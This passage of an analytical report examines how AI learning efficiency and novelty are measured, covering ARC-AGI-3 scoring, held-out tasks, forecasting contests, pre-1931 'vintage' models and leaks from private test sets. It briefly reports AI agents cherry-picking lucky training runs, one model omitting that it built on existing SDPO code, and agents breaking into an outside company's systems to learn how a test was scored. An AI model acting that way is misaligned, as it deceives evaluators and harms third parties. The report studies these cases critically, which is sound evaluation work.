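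All these baselines leave out people who failed the level. In one public game, only 2 of 14 people finished all the levels, so the baseline for the final level comes from two people. Matching the baseline therefore means matching a typical successful player, who may be much better than a typical person. But the participants earned $5 for each game they solved and no bonus for using fewer actions, so they may have used more actions than necessary.

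### What an action count leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but the action count reflects only the experience a system gets during the test. If the newcomer and the veteran each gain 10 useful bits per action, the newcomer needs 30 actions and the veteran needs 10. With a human baseline of 10 actions, the veteran scores 100% on that level and the newcomer scores 11%, even though Chollet's formula put the newcomer far ahead.

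The same problem affects comparisons between AI systems and people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating AI from people. The model needed little experience of these particular games, but we can't tell from the action count whether it learned quickly or had already practised on something similar.

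Some systems have had relevant training before the test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a leading competition entry whose agents learn a game's rules during play and save them in files. The system trains no weights on the test games, but one of the ARC-AGI-3 submissions switches after six hours to weights already adjusted by reinforcement learning. The action count does not include this earlier training.

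The count also excludes reasoning, so a model can work through the consequences of possible moves at any length before it acts. Chollet noted that one could measure efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk instead of information. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that actions can stand in for several of these, since a player who takes fewer actions needs less data and runs into fewer hazards. But the number of actions is a poor measure of computation. One of GPT-6 Astra's best runs cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize reports the cost next to the score.

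Only the novelty of the games keeps earlier preparation from mattering. If a game resembles nothing in the veteran's training, the veteran loses its 800-bit head start and has to learn from the game like the newcomer. Designers can check a new game against published ones, but not against training games a developer keeps secret. A low action count is therefore strong evidence of efficient learning only if there is separate reason to think the system had not practised on similar games.

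### Can anyone compute it?

Gurevich's more basic objection to the formula is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language normally changes H by at most a fixed amount, which theorists can ignore when they study very long strings. But Chollet uses ratios, and adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a ratio can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, a task's generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language, but in another language, where every complexity is higher by a million, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

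Choosing one simple language for everyone would remove the ambiguity, as Gurevich concedes, but no algorithm can compute H for every string, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. A compression program can find a short description of a string, but a shorter one may always exist, so the program gives only an upper limit on H. Upper limits don't help much with a ratio, because the true numerator and denominator could both be far lower.

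Chollet defends the formula as a guide for research and test design. Gurevich agrees that it can serve this purpose, and thinks the approach doesn't really depend on the mathematics. This seems right. The formula explains why a test should control for priors, experience and novelty, even though no one can use it to calculate a model's intelligence. A milestone can't require a certain value of I, because no judge could determine it. Its terms have to specify something countable, such as actions, and its designers have to show that the count tracks learning ability.

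That second step is still incomplete. When Gurevich brought up Chollet's model with the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Valiant asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else, and he proposed large studies of people and of future AI solvers to find out.

### Whose prior knowledge?

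Chollet's practical advice is hard to apply to language models. He wrote that a test should assume a particular set of priors and that evaluators should not use it on AI systems that have more. Read strictly, this excludes any model trained on a large part of the web, because the priors he had in mind are very basic. They come from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with some understanding of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-3 limits its games to similar concepts and leaves out letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

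Language models can arguably still be tested, because most of what they know is irrelevant to such games and so hardly adds to P. This is plausible for knowledge of history or French but less so for millions of practice games, and outsiders can't measure how many of those a closed model has played or how much it learned from them. The formula doesn't solve this problem, so the organisers have to rely on the games being novel.

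Others may object to using human priors, since a machine could be highly intelligent in ways that these games don't measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure that does not take people as its reference point. Chollet replies that every learner needs some assumptions, and that tasks of human concern are the only ones people can currently evaluate meaningfully. That is a good enough reason if the milestone is meant to show human-like general ability, but Chollet says it is still an open question which priors people have. The human testers also had more than Core Knowledge to draw on. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles, but adults in San Francisco have had plenty of practice with screens and games.

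A related complaint is that people can look at the grid with a visual system that language models lack. *ARC-AGI-3* responds that a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from zero to near-perfect. The model received the game through the same interface both times, so poor perception could not have caused the zero score. This is convincing for that game, but other games may place different demands on perception.

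### Does squaring distort the score?

Critics of ARC-AGI-3's scoring say that squaring makes modest shortfalls look enormous. The agent in the five-level example completed four levels but scored only 16.7%. It would have scored 30% with the plain ratio h/a. *ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring as a way to separate near-human play from clearly worse play, and to give little credit for trying moves at random. With the plain ratio, an agent that took twice as many actions as the human baseline would still get half the credit.

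Squaring can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose one agent completes all five levels with twice the human number of actions, and another matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck. The first scores 25% and the second scores 40%. With plain ratios, the first would lead by 50% to 40%. *ARC-AGI-3* says the cap ensures that completing more levels is always rewarded. This is true for a single agent that keeps playing, but an agent that completes more levels than another can still score lower.

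The rule for stopping slow agents can lower scores more than it appears to. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. But an agent can reach later levels only by completing earlier ones. An agent that needed 60 actions to understand level 1 and then played the other four levels at human speed would score 94% without the limit, but zero if the Foundation stopped it on level 1.

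The effect of the squaring depends on a milestone's threshold. An agent that is equally efficient on every level can use at most 1.41 times the human number of actions to score 50%, whereas plain ratios would allow twice the number. To score 100%, it must match the human baseline under either rule. Once systems reach 100%, the score can't distinguish between them. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached that point with one test setup. Publishing the number of levels completed and the raw action counts would let readers apply a different rule.

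### Does the route to a capability matter?

A more practical objection is that what AI systems can do affects people, however the systems learned to do it. A developer could transform the economy without ever building an efficient learner, by paying for vast amounts of training in thousands of occupations. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes much of this. It describes current reasoning models as able to automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and it predicts that AI agents will eventually transform most of the economy.

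The objection is correct about milestones for particular capabilities, as the example of the model trained to fix bugs showed. Learning efficiency is more informative about work for which developers have no training data or no reliable way to check answers. They can't train a system for such work in advance, so one that needs enormous amounts of practice will struggle, however many other skills it already has.

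## Can a test be made of tasks nobody could have prepared for?

Action counts depend on the novelty of the games, and organisers have two main ways to make tasks new to both a model and its developers. They can keep a whole kind of task, called a held-out task family, from developers until the test. They can also test a model on things that happened or that people wrote after its training ended.

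### Contests that hid the game

In 1992 Barney Pell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued that the people who wrote game-playing programs were doing most of the interesting analysis themselves. He proposed a contest called Metagame, in which a generator would produce a new game, each program would receive the rules, and the programs would play without human help. Nobody could study the game beforehand because it did not exist yet. But the generator produced only "symmetric chess-like games", in which two players move and capture pieces on a board. Programmers could still build in advice that suited the whole class. Pell's own program, Metagamer, included such advice, for example to value pieces that can reach many squares.

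The General Game Playing competition, which researchers at Stanford started in 2005, used a much wider class of games. Programs received the rules of each game in a formal language based on logic and had a short time to process them before play. In its original form, the language could describe any finite game without chance or hidden information. Entrants couldn't prepare for a particular game, so they worked on what all the games had in common. From 2007 the leading programs relied on using the rules to simulate many partly random games and choosing the moves that tended to win. This method requires software that processes the rules quickly, but little understanding of any one game.

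The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, withheld even the rules of its games. In the original track, a program saw the objects on the screen and could try out moves in a simulator, but it had only 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The organisers published some games for practice and kept others for scoring. Entrants concentrated on search methods that worked within that time limit, and a later track had no simulator.

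Shimon Whiteson and colleagues described the underlying problem in their 2011 paper *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers were testing learning methods on a few standard problems, and could adjust a method until it suited those problems. The paper proposed drawing test problems at random from a wide distribution, with one set for tuning and another for the final test. In a stricter version, the distribution is also secret, so designers can't fit a method to it as the game-playing entrants fitted theirs to a rule language.

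Google researchers applied the idea to language models in 2021 with FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. To test the model on one cluster, they fine-tuned it only on others, with each task written as an instruction. They also left out closely related clusters. For example, they excluded paraphrasing when testing whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples.

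However, FLAN's held-out clusters were missing only from the fine-tuning data. The model had already been pretrained on web text, in which people translate, paraphrase and argue about what follows from what. The experiment showed that practice in following instructions carries over from some tasks to others, but it couldn't show how a model performs on a kind of task that appears nowhere in its training. The researchers had also chosen the clusters themselves, so the held-out tasks were not new in Chollet's developer-aware sense.

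### How different is different enough?

Entrants in all these contests tuned their programs to whatever they could see, so the value of a held-out task family depends on how much it differs from the visible tasks. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to measure that difference. They required each game to differ from existing video games and from the games they had already made. They treat two games as probably too alike if one program for both saves at least half the code of two separate solutions, because shared code reflects shared structure.

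Suppose that each game takes 500 lines of code to solve on its own.

| Lines that serve both games | Length of one program for both | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 250 | 750 | 25% |
| 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% |

This threshold is lenient, since two games that share four-fifths of their solutions still count as different. If every program is as short as possible, one that solves both games can't be shorter than the solution to either. The saving can then reach 50% only if the two solutions are the same length and one of them solves both games. Real programs are longer than they need to be, and a clever joint program may save more than the table suggests, so the test can catch some pairs that are merely similar. A threshold of 25% would catch many more.

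The test also compares games only two at a time. A 500-line game could be assembled from five 100-line mechanics, each taken from a different older game. It would share only 100 lines with any one of them, a saving of 10%, yet a player who knew all five older games would only have to learn how the parts fit together. ARC-AGI-3 is prone to this problem because its designers give each game several mechanics and create difficulty by combining them. A better check would measure how much code a new game needs beyond what is already in the library of known games. This is close to Chollet's formula, which measures the part of a solution that a system does not already have.

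A language model's library is everything in its training data. Pell could assume that a program had only the knowledge its author put in. But a model trained on much of the public web has learned from rule books, walkthroughs, puzzle collections, past exam papers and the source code of many games, and its developer can't list what it learned. Hardly any established kind of written task is missing from that data, so if an organiser holds out an existing family of tasks, the model has probably already trained on it.

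The remaining option is to invent a new family of tasks, which is slow. ARC Prize set up its own game studio to do this, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that finding ideas was often harder than building the games. Publishing examples reveals part of the new family, because developers can make similar tasks from them. ARC Prize therefore advises designers to make private sets unlike anything they publish. Public examples would then show developers how to connect a system to the test but reveal little about the private tasks.

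### Questions about next month

A test can also use events that haven't happened yet. No developer can train a model on the outcome of next month's court case. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI programs and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events. An outsider can easily check compliance from a dated record of the forecasts, without seeing any training data.

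Bots have improved quickly in these contests. In spring 2025 the professionals led the best bots by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). For scale, when events have a true 50% chance, a forecaster who picks 30% or 70% at random scores about 9 points per question less than one who says 50%.

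Developers can't have a bot memorize the answers to new forecasting questions, but they can prepare it for the types of question that recur. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) therefore goes too far in calling forecasting an "ungameable" measure of general intelligence. The winner of the Metaculus bot contest in late 2024 grouped related questions to keep the answers consistent, averaged several runs of two models, and told the models that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve as "yes". The winner's bot scored 13.2 on the platform's scale for comparing bots. Metaculus's own plain template scored 6.2 with one of the same two models, on largely the same questions. The margins of error overlap, and the winner also used more news sources, but the harness probably accounts for much of the difference.

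A forecaster can gain a lot from base rates alone, as a rough calculation from Bosse and colleagues' results on 1,499 questions shows. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. About 29% of the questions resolved as "yes", so a forecaster who always says 29% scores 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. Knowing only how often such questions resolve as "yes" is therefore enough to achieve more than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over always saying 50%. The long-run "yes" rate on Metaculus is about 30%, almost the same as in this set.

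Organisers can limit the effect of the harness by giving every model the same one. Metaculus does this with its template bots, which differ only in the model they use. In late 2024, newer models generally did better in these comparisons, although one earlier ranking was different.

Difficulty is harder to hold constant, since each season's questions are about different events. The best bots' absolute score fell from 62 in the third quarter of 2024 to 29 in the fourth. Metaculus attributed the fall to having chosen more uncertain questions and believed that the bots had improved. A milestone that required a fixed score could thus become easier or harder to reach without any change in the systems. Comparing bots with people on the same questions largely avoids this problem.

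Luck also matters more than in most tests, because each event happens only once. If a bot gives 60% to events that really have a 70% chance, it takes about 84 of them for the ten-point gap to equal two standard errors. In late 2024 the professionals led the top bot by 8.9 points on 96 questions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an 18.8-point lead for the professionals to a 1-point lead for the bot.

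### Searching the web without finding the answer

Forecasters need to look things up, and web access is harmless when the event lies in the future. But if someone tests a model on past events to get results quickly, a search may turn up the outcome. Bosse and colleagues dealt with this by separating research from forecasting. In October 2025, AI agents searched the web and saved what they found. The forecasting models then gave probabilities based on the saved material, and their instructions presented the date of the research as the current date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after the research had finished, so Gemini used material that GPT-5 had collected.

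Saved research lets an organiser test later models on the same questions, but only models whose training data end before the events. A recent enough model may have learned the outcome in training, and the organiser has to rely on the developer's word about when the data end. Dating the forecast no longer removes the need for that trust, because the forecast is made after the events.

### Inventing what others had just published

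Recent research can also supply unseen tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI experiment called InnovationEval, which asks a model to invent a method as good as one that human researchers published too late to be in the model's training data. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a specialised AI chip, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

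While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested them too and, in a separate run, gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorized | Highest score, but below SDPO's |
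| Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorized | Tried SDPO, gave up after poor early results, and stayed below it |
| Fable 5 with the paper | Given in full | Still below SDPO's |

Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. This is the old-family problem again, because the models had read plenty about how to train models, even if they hadn't read this paper. Both models that did not know SDPO also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch rightly excluded these gains, since picking the best of many runs inflates a score, as it did on Chatbot Arena.

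The runs in which the model was given the paper are as informative as the runs without it. If a model can't match SDPO even with the paper, its low score without the paper can't be due only to a lack of ideas, because it also struggles to carry them out. An organiser who wants to measure invention therefore needs to run this control on every model. The test also needs more than one target method, because any one paper may be unusually easy or hard to rediscover.

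An outsider could easily misread the result of this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name and built its method from a partial version of it. Epoch knew this from the record of the model's work, but someone with only the score and the write-up might have thought the model had invented the method.

### Training only on the past

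A developer can train a model on old text and test it on anything later, instead of waiting for new material. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would consider a system that could do this artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which an AI system has to rediscover a known breakthrough using only the knowledge that preceded it.

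Training a model only on old text can also hold out task families that web text covers. Computer programming, for example, is held out from a model whose training text ends in 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) of English text from before 1931. They gave a series of such "vintage" models a few Python functions as examples and asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, the model was shown a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the inverse function by changing a plus sign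 to a minus sign.

That is a small feat, but if a modern model did it, nobody could tell whether the model was just recalling its training data. For the same reason, a vintage model writing a long original program would be strong evidence of generalization.

No one has come close to building a model that can derive general relativity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that it sometimes produced suggestive answers. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without showing an understanding of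 how the phenomena were related.

### Keeping the future out

The vintage model talkie was contaminated, although Levine and colleagues write that such models are free of contamination by construction. It can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though the team had built a filter to remove anachronistic documents. Modern text can get through because libraries misdate some books and some old books carry modern introductions and footnotes. Older software for reading scanned pages makes so many mistakes that models trained on its output reach only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software reads more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts that were not on the page.

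Hla's models had the same problem. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model included some data from after 1900, so this version starts from a separate base that excludes it. Even a few misdated physics books could spoil the result of a test of general relativity.

One way to look for leaks is to measure how surprising later events are to the model. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, but most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s. The delay may be because the 1930s were much like the 1920s, or because text from the 1930s and 1940s slipped into the training data. The measurement can't separate these explanations.

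Modern knowledge can also enter after pretraining, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. The talkie team took its first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. It then used one current Claude model to judge the answers and another to produce practice conversations. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. The judge could pass on some physics in the same way it passed on that style.

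### Would a failure in 1911 mean anything?

Even a perfectly clean model would be small by current standards. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. *GPT-1905*, whose training text stops just before special relativity, had about 40 billion. In *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, Wilkowski (2026) discusses a newer model with a 1913 cutoff and considers the shortage of usable historical text the main barrier to making such models very large. Levine and colleagues are more hopeful and expect to collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

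The original ChatGPT wouldn't have derived general relativity either. If a model of that size fails, it is most likely too small, so its failure is almost no evidence of what the same training method could do with more data. Almost every human would fail too, so the test is far too strict to detect a system with ordinary human abilities. Training a modern "twin" on web text, as the talkie team did, at least shows how much of a vintage model's weakness comes from its data. On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

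A pass would be hard to interpret because general relativity would be, in Chollet's terms, new to the system but not to its developers. They can choose which old physics to emphasise, reward promising steps in training, and ask leading questions. Hla's prompts included the thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration, which was one of Einstein's most important starting points. Such prompting is reasonable in exploratory research, but in a milestone it would amount to task-specific engineering, which an honestly applied cutoff date would not prevent. Forecasting contests are stronger in this respect because nobody, including the developers, knows next month's events.

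Someone would also have to decide what counts as deriving the theory. The orbit of Mercury is a poor criterion, since astronomers had measured its unexplained drift long before 1911 and a model could adjust a formula to fit. The bending of starlight is a better one, because the correct figure appeared in no text of the time. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would deflect light by about 0.83 arcseconds, and the finished theory gives about 1.75. A judge would need to check the derivation as well as the number. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. A judge should therefore ask for one law and test it on cases the model has not seen.

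### Fresh tasks run out

A test stops being new as soon as developers can read it. SDPO worked as an unseen target for one generation of models but not for their successors, all within 2026. Resolved forecasting questions become practice material for the next season's bots. Organisers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, and each batch takes work to produce. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 news articles and company reports, from which AI agents drafted 14,073 questions. Only 1,499 passed the checks for quality, clarity and duplication. An expert needed 13 minutes on average to settle a question properly, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

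AI agents settled the questions instead, with an estimated error rate of about 5%. This is cheap, but the three main agents that decided the outcomes ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the best forecaster. If the model tends to misread a type of source, it could make the same mistake in both roles and be scored as correct. The agents also tended to accept search results at face value. None of the three would have cancelled any question, but a human expert who checked 100 found three that needed cancelling.

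Some organisers get new tasks with less work. Mathematical olympiads publish fresh problems every year, which is one reason people bet on them, and some prizes collect their test tasks only after entries have closed. Keeping the tasks secret can also make a test set last longer. The 1911 test is unusual because it can be reused for each new model, which is trained from scratch on old text. However, the developers will remember which hints brought the last model closest to passing.

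## How well do private test sets stay private?

Keeping tasks secret makes a test last longer, but if a model runs on its developer's computers, the organiser has to send the tasks there to test it. Organisers therefore divide their tasks into sets with different degrees of secrecy. ARC Prize has three sets for each version of its benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives their sizes for the newest version.

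| Set | Games | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | To show what the test is like |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the servers of developers whose models it tests | Official scores for commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a very small number of partners | The prize competition |

ARC Prize can guard the fully private set closely because competitors hand over their software. According to the games newsletter Push to Talk, the private games run only on the organiser's server. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the equivalent set for ARC-AGI-2 "theoretically free from leakage". But the developers of the best commercial models don't hand over their weights, so ARC Prize has to test those models on the semi-private set.

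### Sending the test to the developer

In a test on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's software sends the first screen of a game to the developer's API, the interface through which outside programs use a model. The model replies with a move, and the software makes that move and sends back the next screen, repeating this until the game ends. ARC Prize keeps the game's code, but the developer's servers handle every screen the model reaches and every move it makes, and a record of these from a completed game is a worked solution.

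As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every developer to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, which is a promise not to keep the test material. ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that tasks may still leak over time. The policy does not provide for inspecting a developer's logs or training data. Some tests also use a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. That reasoning may well describe how the game works, and someone has to store it until the game ends.

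Every test is another chance for the tasks to leak. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If each developer had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of accidentally keeping the tasks, the chance that at least one of the 14 had kept them would be about 25%. ARC Prize mainly protects against this gradual exposure by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

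Commercial models qualify for the official leaderboard only if their API earns more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to make a model that works well in general. The rule should exclude a model built only to pass the test, but it protects less against a large company that adds a few million lookalike puzzles to its training data, because its customers would probably never notice. A large company also has more to gain from a good score.

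Two other rules limit each test to one run and $10,000. ARC Prize has been flexible about both. It tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses, so it sent the same 55 games to OpenAI's servers up to 12 times, and it reports costs of $17,000 to $50,000 per run. The single-run rule evidently applies to each combination of settings. Reporting only the best of 12 results lets luck raise the score, though not by much here, since all six scores with the developer-designed harness were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

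ARC Prize also switches off web search, because a search query could expose a task online. The system being tested can itself threaten secrecy. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

If ARC Prize has reason to believe that a developer has targeted its tasks, it investigates. It can then remove the result, announce the removal, and ban the developer, permanently if necessary. The embarrassment of a public ban gives large AI companies some reason to comply. But ARC Prize has to notice a violation first, and it relies partly on comparing scores to do so.

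### The gap between public and private scores

Anyone can practise on the public tasks, so a model may score higher on them than on tasks its developer has never seen. If the semi-private tasks leak, developers can practise on those too, and the gap between public and semi-private scores should shrink. ARC Prize therefore tracks this gap and treats narrowing as a possible sign of a leak. Under a separate rule, outside submissions that it agrees to verify must have public and semi-private scores within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

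The gap also depends on which set is harder, and ARC Prize's accounts of this differ for ARC-AGI-3. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* called the public set "materially easier" than the private one. In its November policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects models to score higher on the semi-private set.

On 14 April ARC Prize updated 15 of the 25 public games and introduced new scoring rules, but these changes can't explain the reversal, because the public set still looked easier afterwards. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that model scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones in June, a difference ARC Prize attributed to the intended difficulty of the sets. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol's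 public score with the official harness as 13.3%, while its leaderboard score was 7.8%. ARC Prize's changelog has no entry after the April one that might explain the reversal.

The remaining explanations are that the policy is mistaken or that it reflects a finding ARC Prize hasn't published, perhaps that stronger models struggle more with the public games. The policy also says which score should be higher, so any mistake is more than a misplaced word, but the June and July results point the other way.

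Outsiders can't settle the matter from human results, because ARC Prize has released those only for the public games, where participants finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). For the private sets it gives only overall scores, according to Stanford's summary page for *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize could publish the completion rate for the semi-private games without revealing how to play them.

A difference in difficulty between the two sets can hide a leak or exaggerate it, depending on which set is harder. Suppose one set is 10 points harder than the other, and a leak adds 8 points to the semi-private score. That score would still be 2 points below the other if the semi-private set is the harder one, but 18 points above it if the semi-private set is easier.

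| | Public score | Semi-private score before leak | Semi-private score after leak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public games easier | 50% | 40% | 48% | Shrinks from 10 points to 2 |
| Public games harder | 40% | 50% | 58% | Grows from 10 points to 18 |

If the public games are harder, an observer waiting for the gap to narrow will miss the leak. The observer may also raise a false alarm when developers practise on the public games, because practice raises the lower score towards the higher one. The difference in difficulty also affects the 15-point rule. A leak would have to add more than 25 points to the semi-private score for the two scores to disagree by too much if the public games are easier, but only more than 5 points if they are harder.

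The gap between public and semi-private scores can grow by one measure and shrink by another. Between the June and July results, the difference grew from 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the public score to the semi-private score fell from 3.5 to 1.7. The lower ratio might look like a clear sign of a leak, although the larger difference would not. The two results come from different models, so neither change is strong evidence about leaks.

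The gap between public and semi-private scores also shrinks as models approach 100%, even without a leak. If a model scores 50% on easier public tasks and 40% on semi-private ones, its odds of success are 1.5 times as high on the public tasks. If that ratio holds as the semi-private score rises to 98.5%, the public score will be 99.0%, and the gap will have shrunk from 10 points to half a point. The best models now score at least 95% on all three semi-private sets, so the comparison is now a weak test for leaks. A system can also reach 100% on public games early, and any later gain it makes on private games then narrows the gap. By the end of July, outside teams on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reported scores of up to 100% on the public games.

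ARC-AGI-2 should suit the comparison better, because ARC Prize matched the difficulty of its sets more closely. But the 3-point limit is very tight for sets of 120 tasks. If each task were an independent draw, a model with a true success rate of 92% on both sets would get scores more than 3 points apart about 40% of the time. Careful matching should reduce this figure, but honest results can still exceed the limit. In the task-by-task results of ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model at its highest reasoning setting passes 114 of the 120 public tasks, or 95%, compared with a semi-private score of 90.4%. One setting lower, it passes 90.8% of the public tasks and scores 88.3% on the semi-private set. The limit doesn't apply to commercial models, but if it did, the model would fail at the highest setting and pass at the lower one.

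Neither check catches a developer who trains on lookalike tasks, since that can raise the public and private scores together. Such training could show up in ARC-AGI-3, whose designers deliberately made the private games different in kind from the public ones. But the more the two sets differ, the harder it is to say how far apart the scores should be. ARC Prize reports that Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who took third place in a mid-competition prize for ARC-AGI-3, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard.

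### What a score gives away

A test set can lose its value even if every item stays secret, because the developer learns something about the items from each score. Suppose that a test has 100 items and a developer enters 100 variants of a model, each with a 50% chance of getting any item right. Their scores will differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 62%. That is about 12 points too high, because the same variant would be expected to score 50% on new items.

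The excess depends on the number of variants and the length of the test.

| Variants tried | 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 6 points | 3 points |

ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set has 100 items, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so a test of that length is not unusually short. Real variants tend to fail on the same items. If they share three-quarters of the variance in their scores, the 12 points become about 6.

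An entrant can learn a lot about a private answer key from scores alone. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of coin-flip answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Some sets will score a little above 50% and others a little below. If the entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, the 100 sets will agree with the answer key on about 54% of questions on average. Taking the majority answer to each question across all the sets then produces answers that are about 79% correct, even though the entrant has never read a question.

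The computer scientist Moritz Hardt used a version of this trick on a finished contest run by the data-science company Kaggle. With 700 submissions, he climbed from about 150th place to sixth on the contest's public leaderboard without looking at the data. His predictions would have been no better than before on fresh data.

Many AI companies test one version of a model after another and keep what scores well. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena allowed companies to do this at scale, and Meta tried 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, includes a small experiment on how much luck can affect a score. They entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies ended up 17 points apart on Arena's scale, with four other models ranked between them. The leaderboard's operators have replied that users keep voting after a model's release,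 so an early advantage due to luck fades. This is a fair point about Chatbot Arena, but a fixed test set has no new votes to correct a lucky score.

Singh and colleagues found a second advantage, which new votes don't remove. When a company's own servers answer Arena users, the company receives their questions, just as it receives semi-private tasks. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. To measure how much this data helps, they trained models with and without it and compared them on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix.

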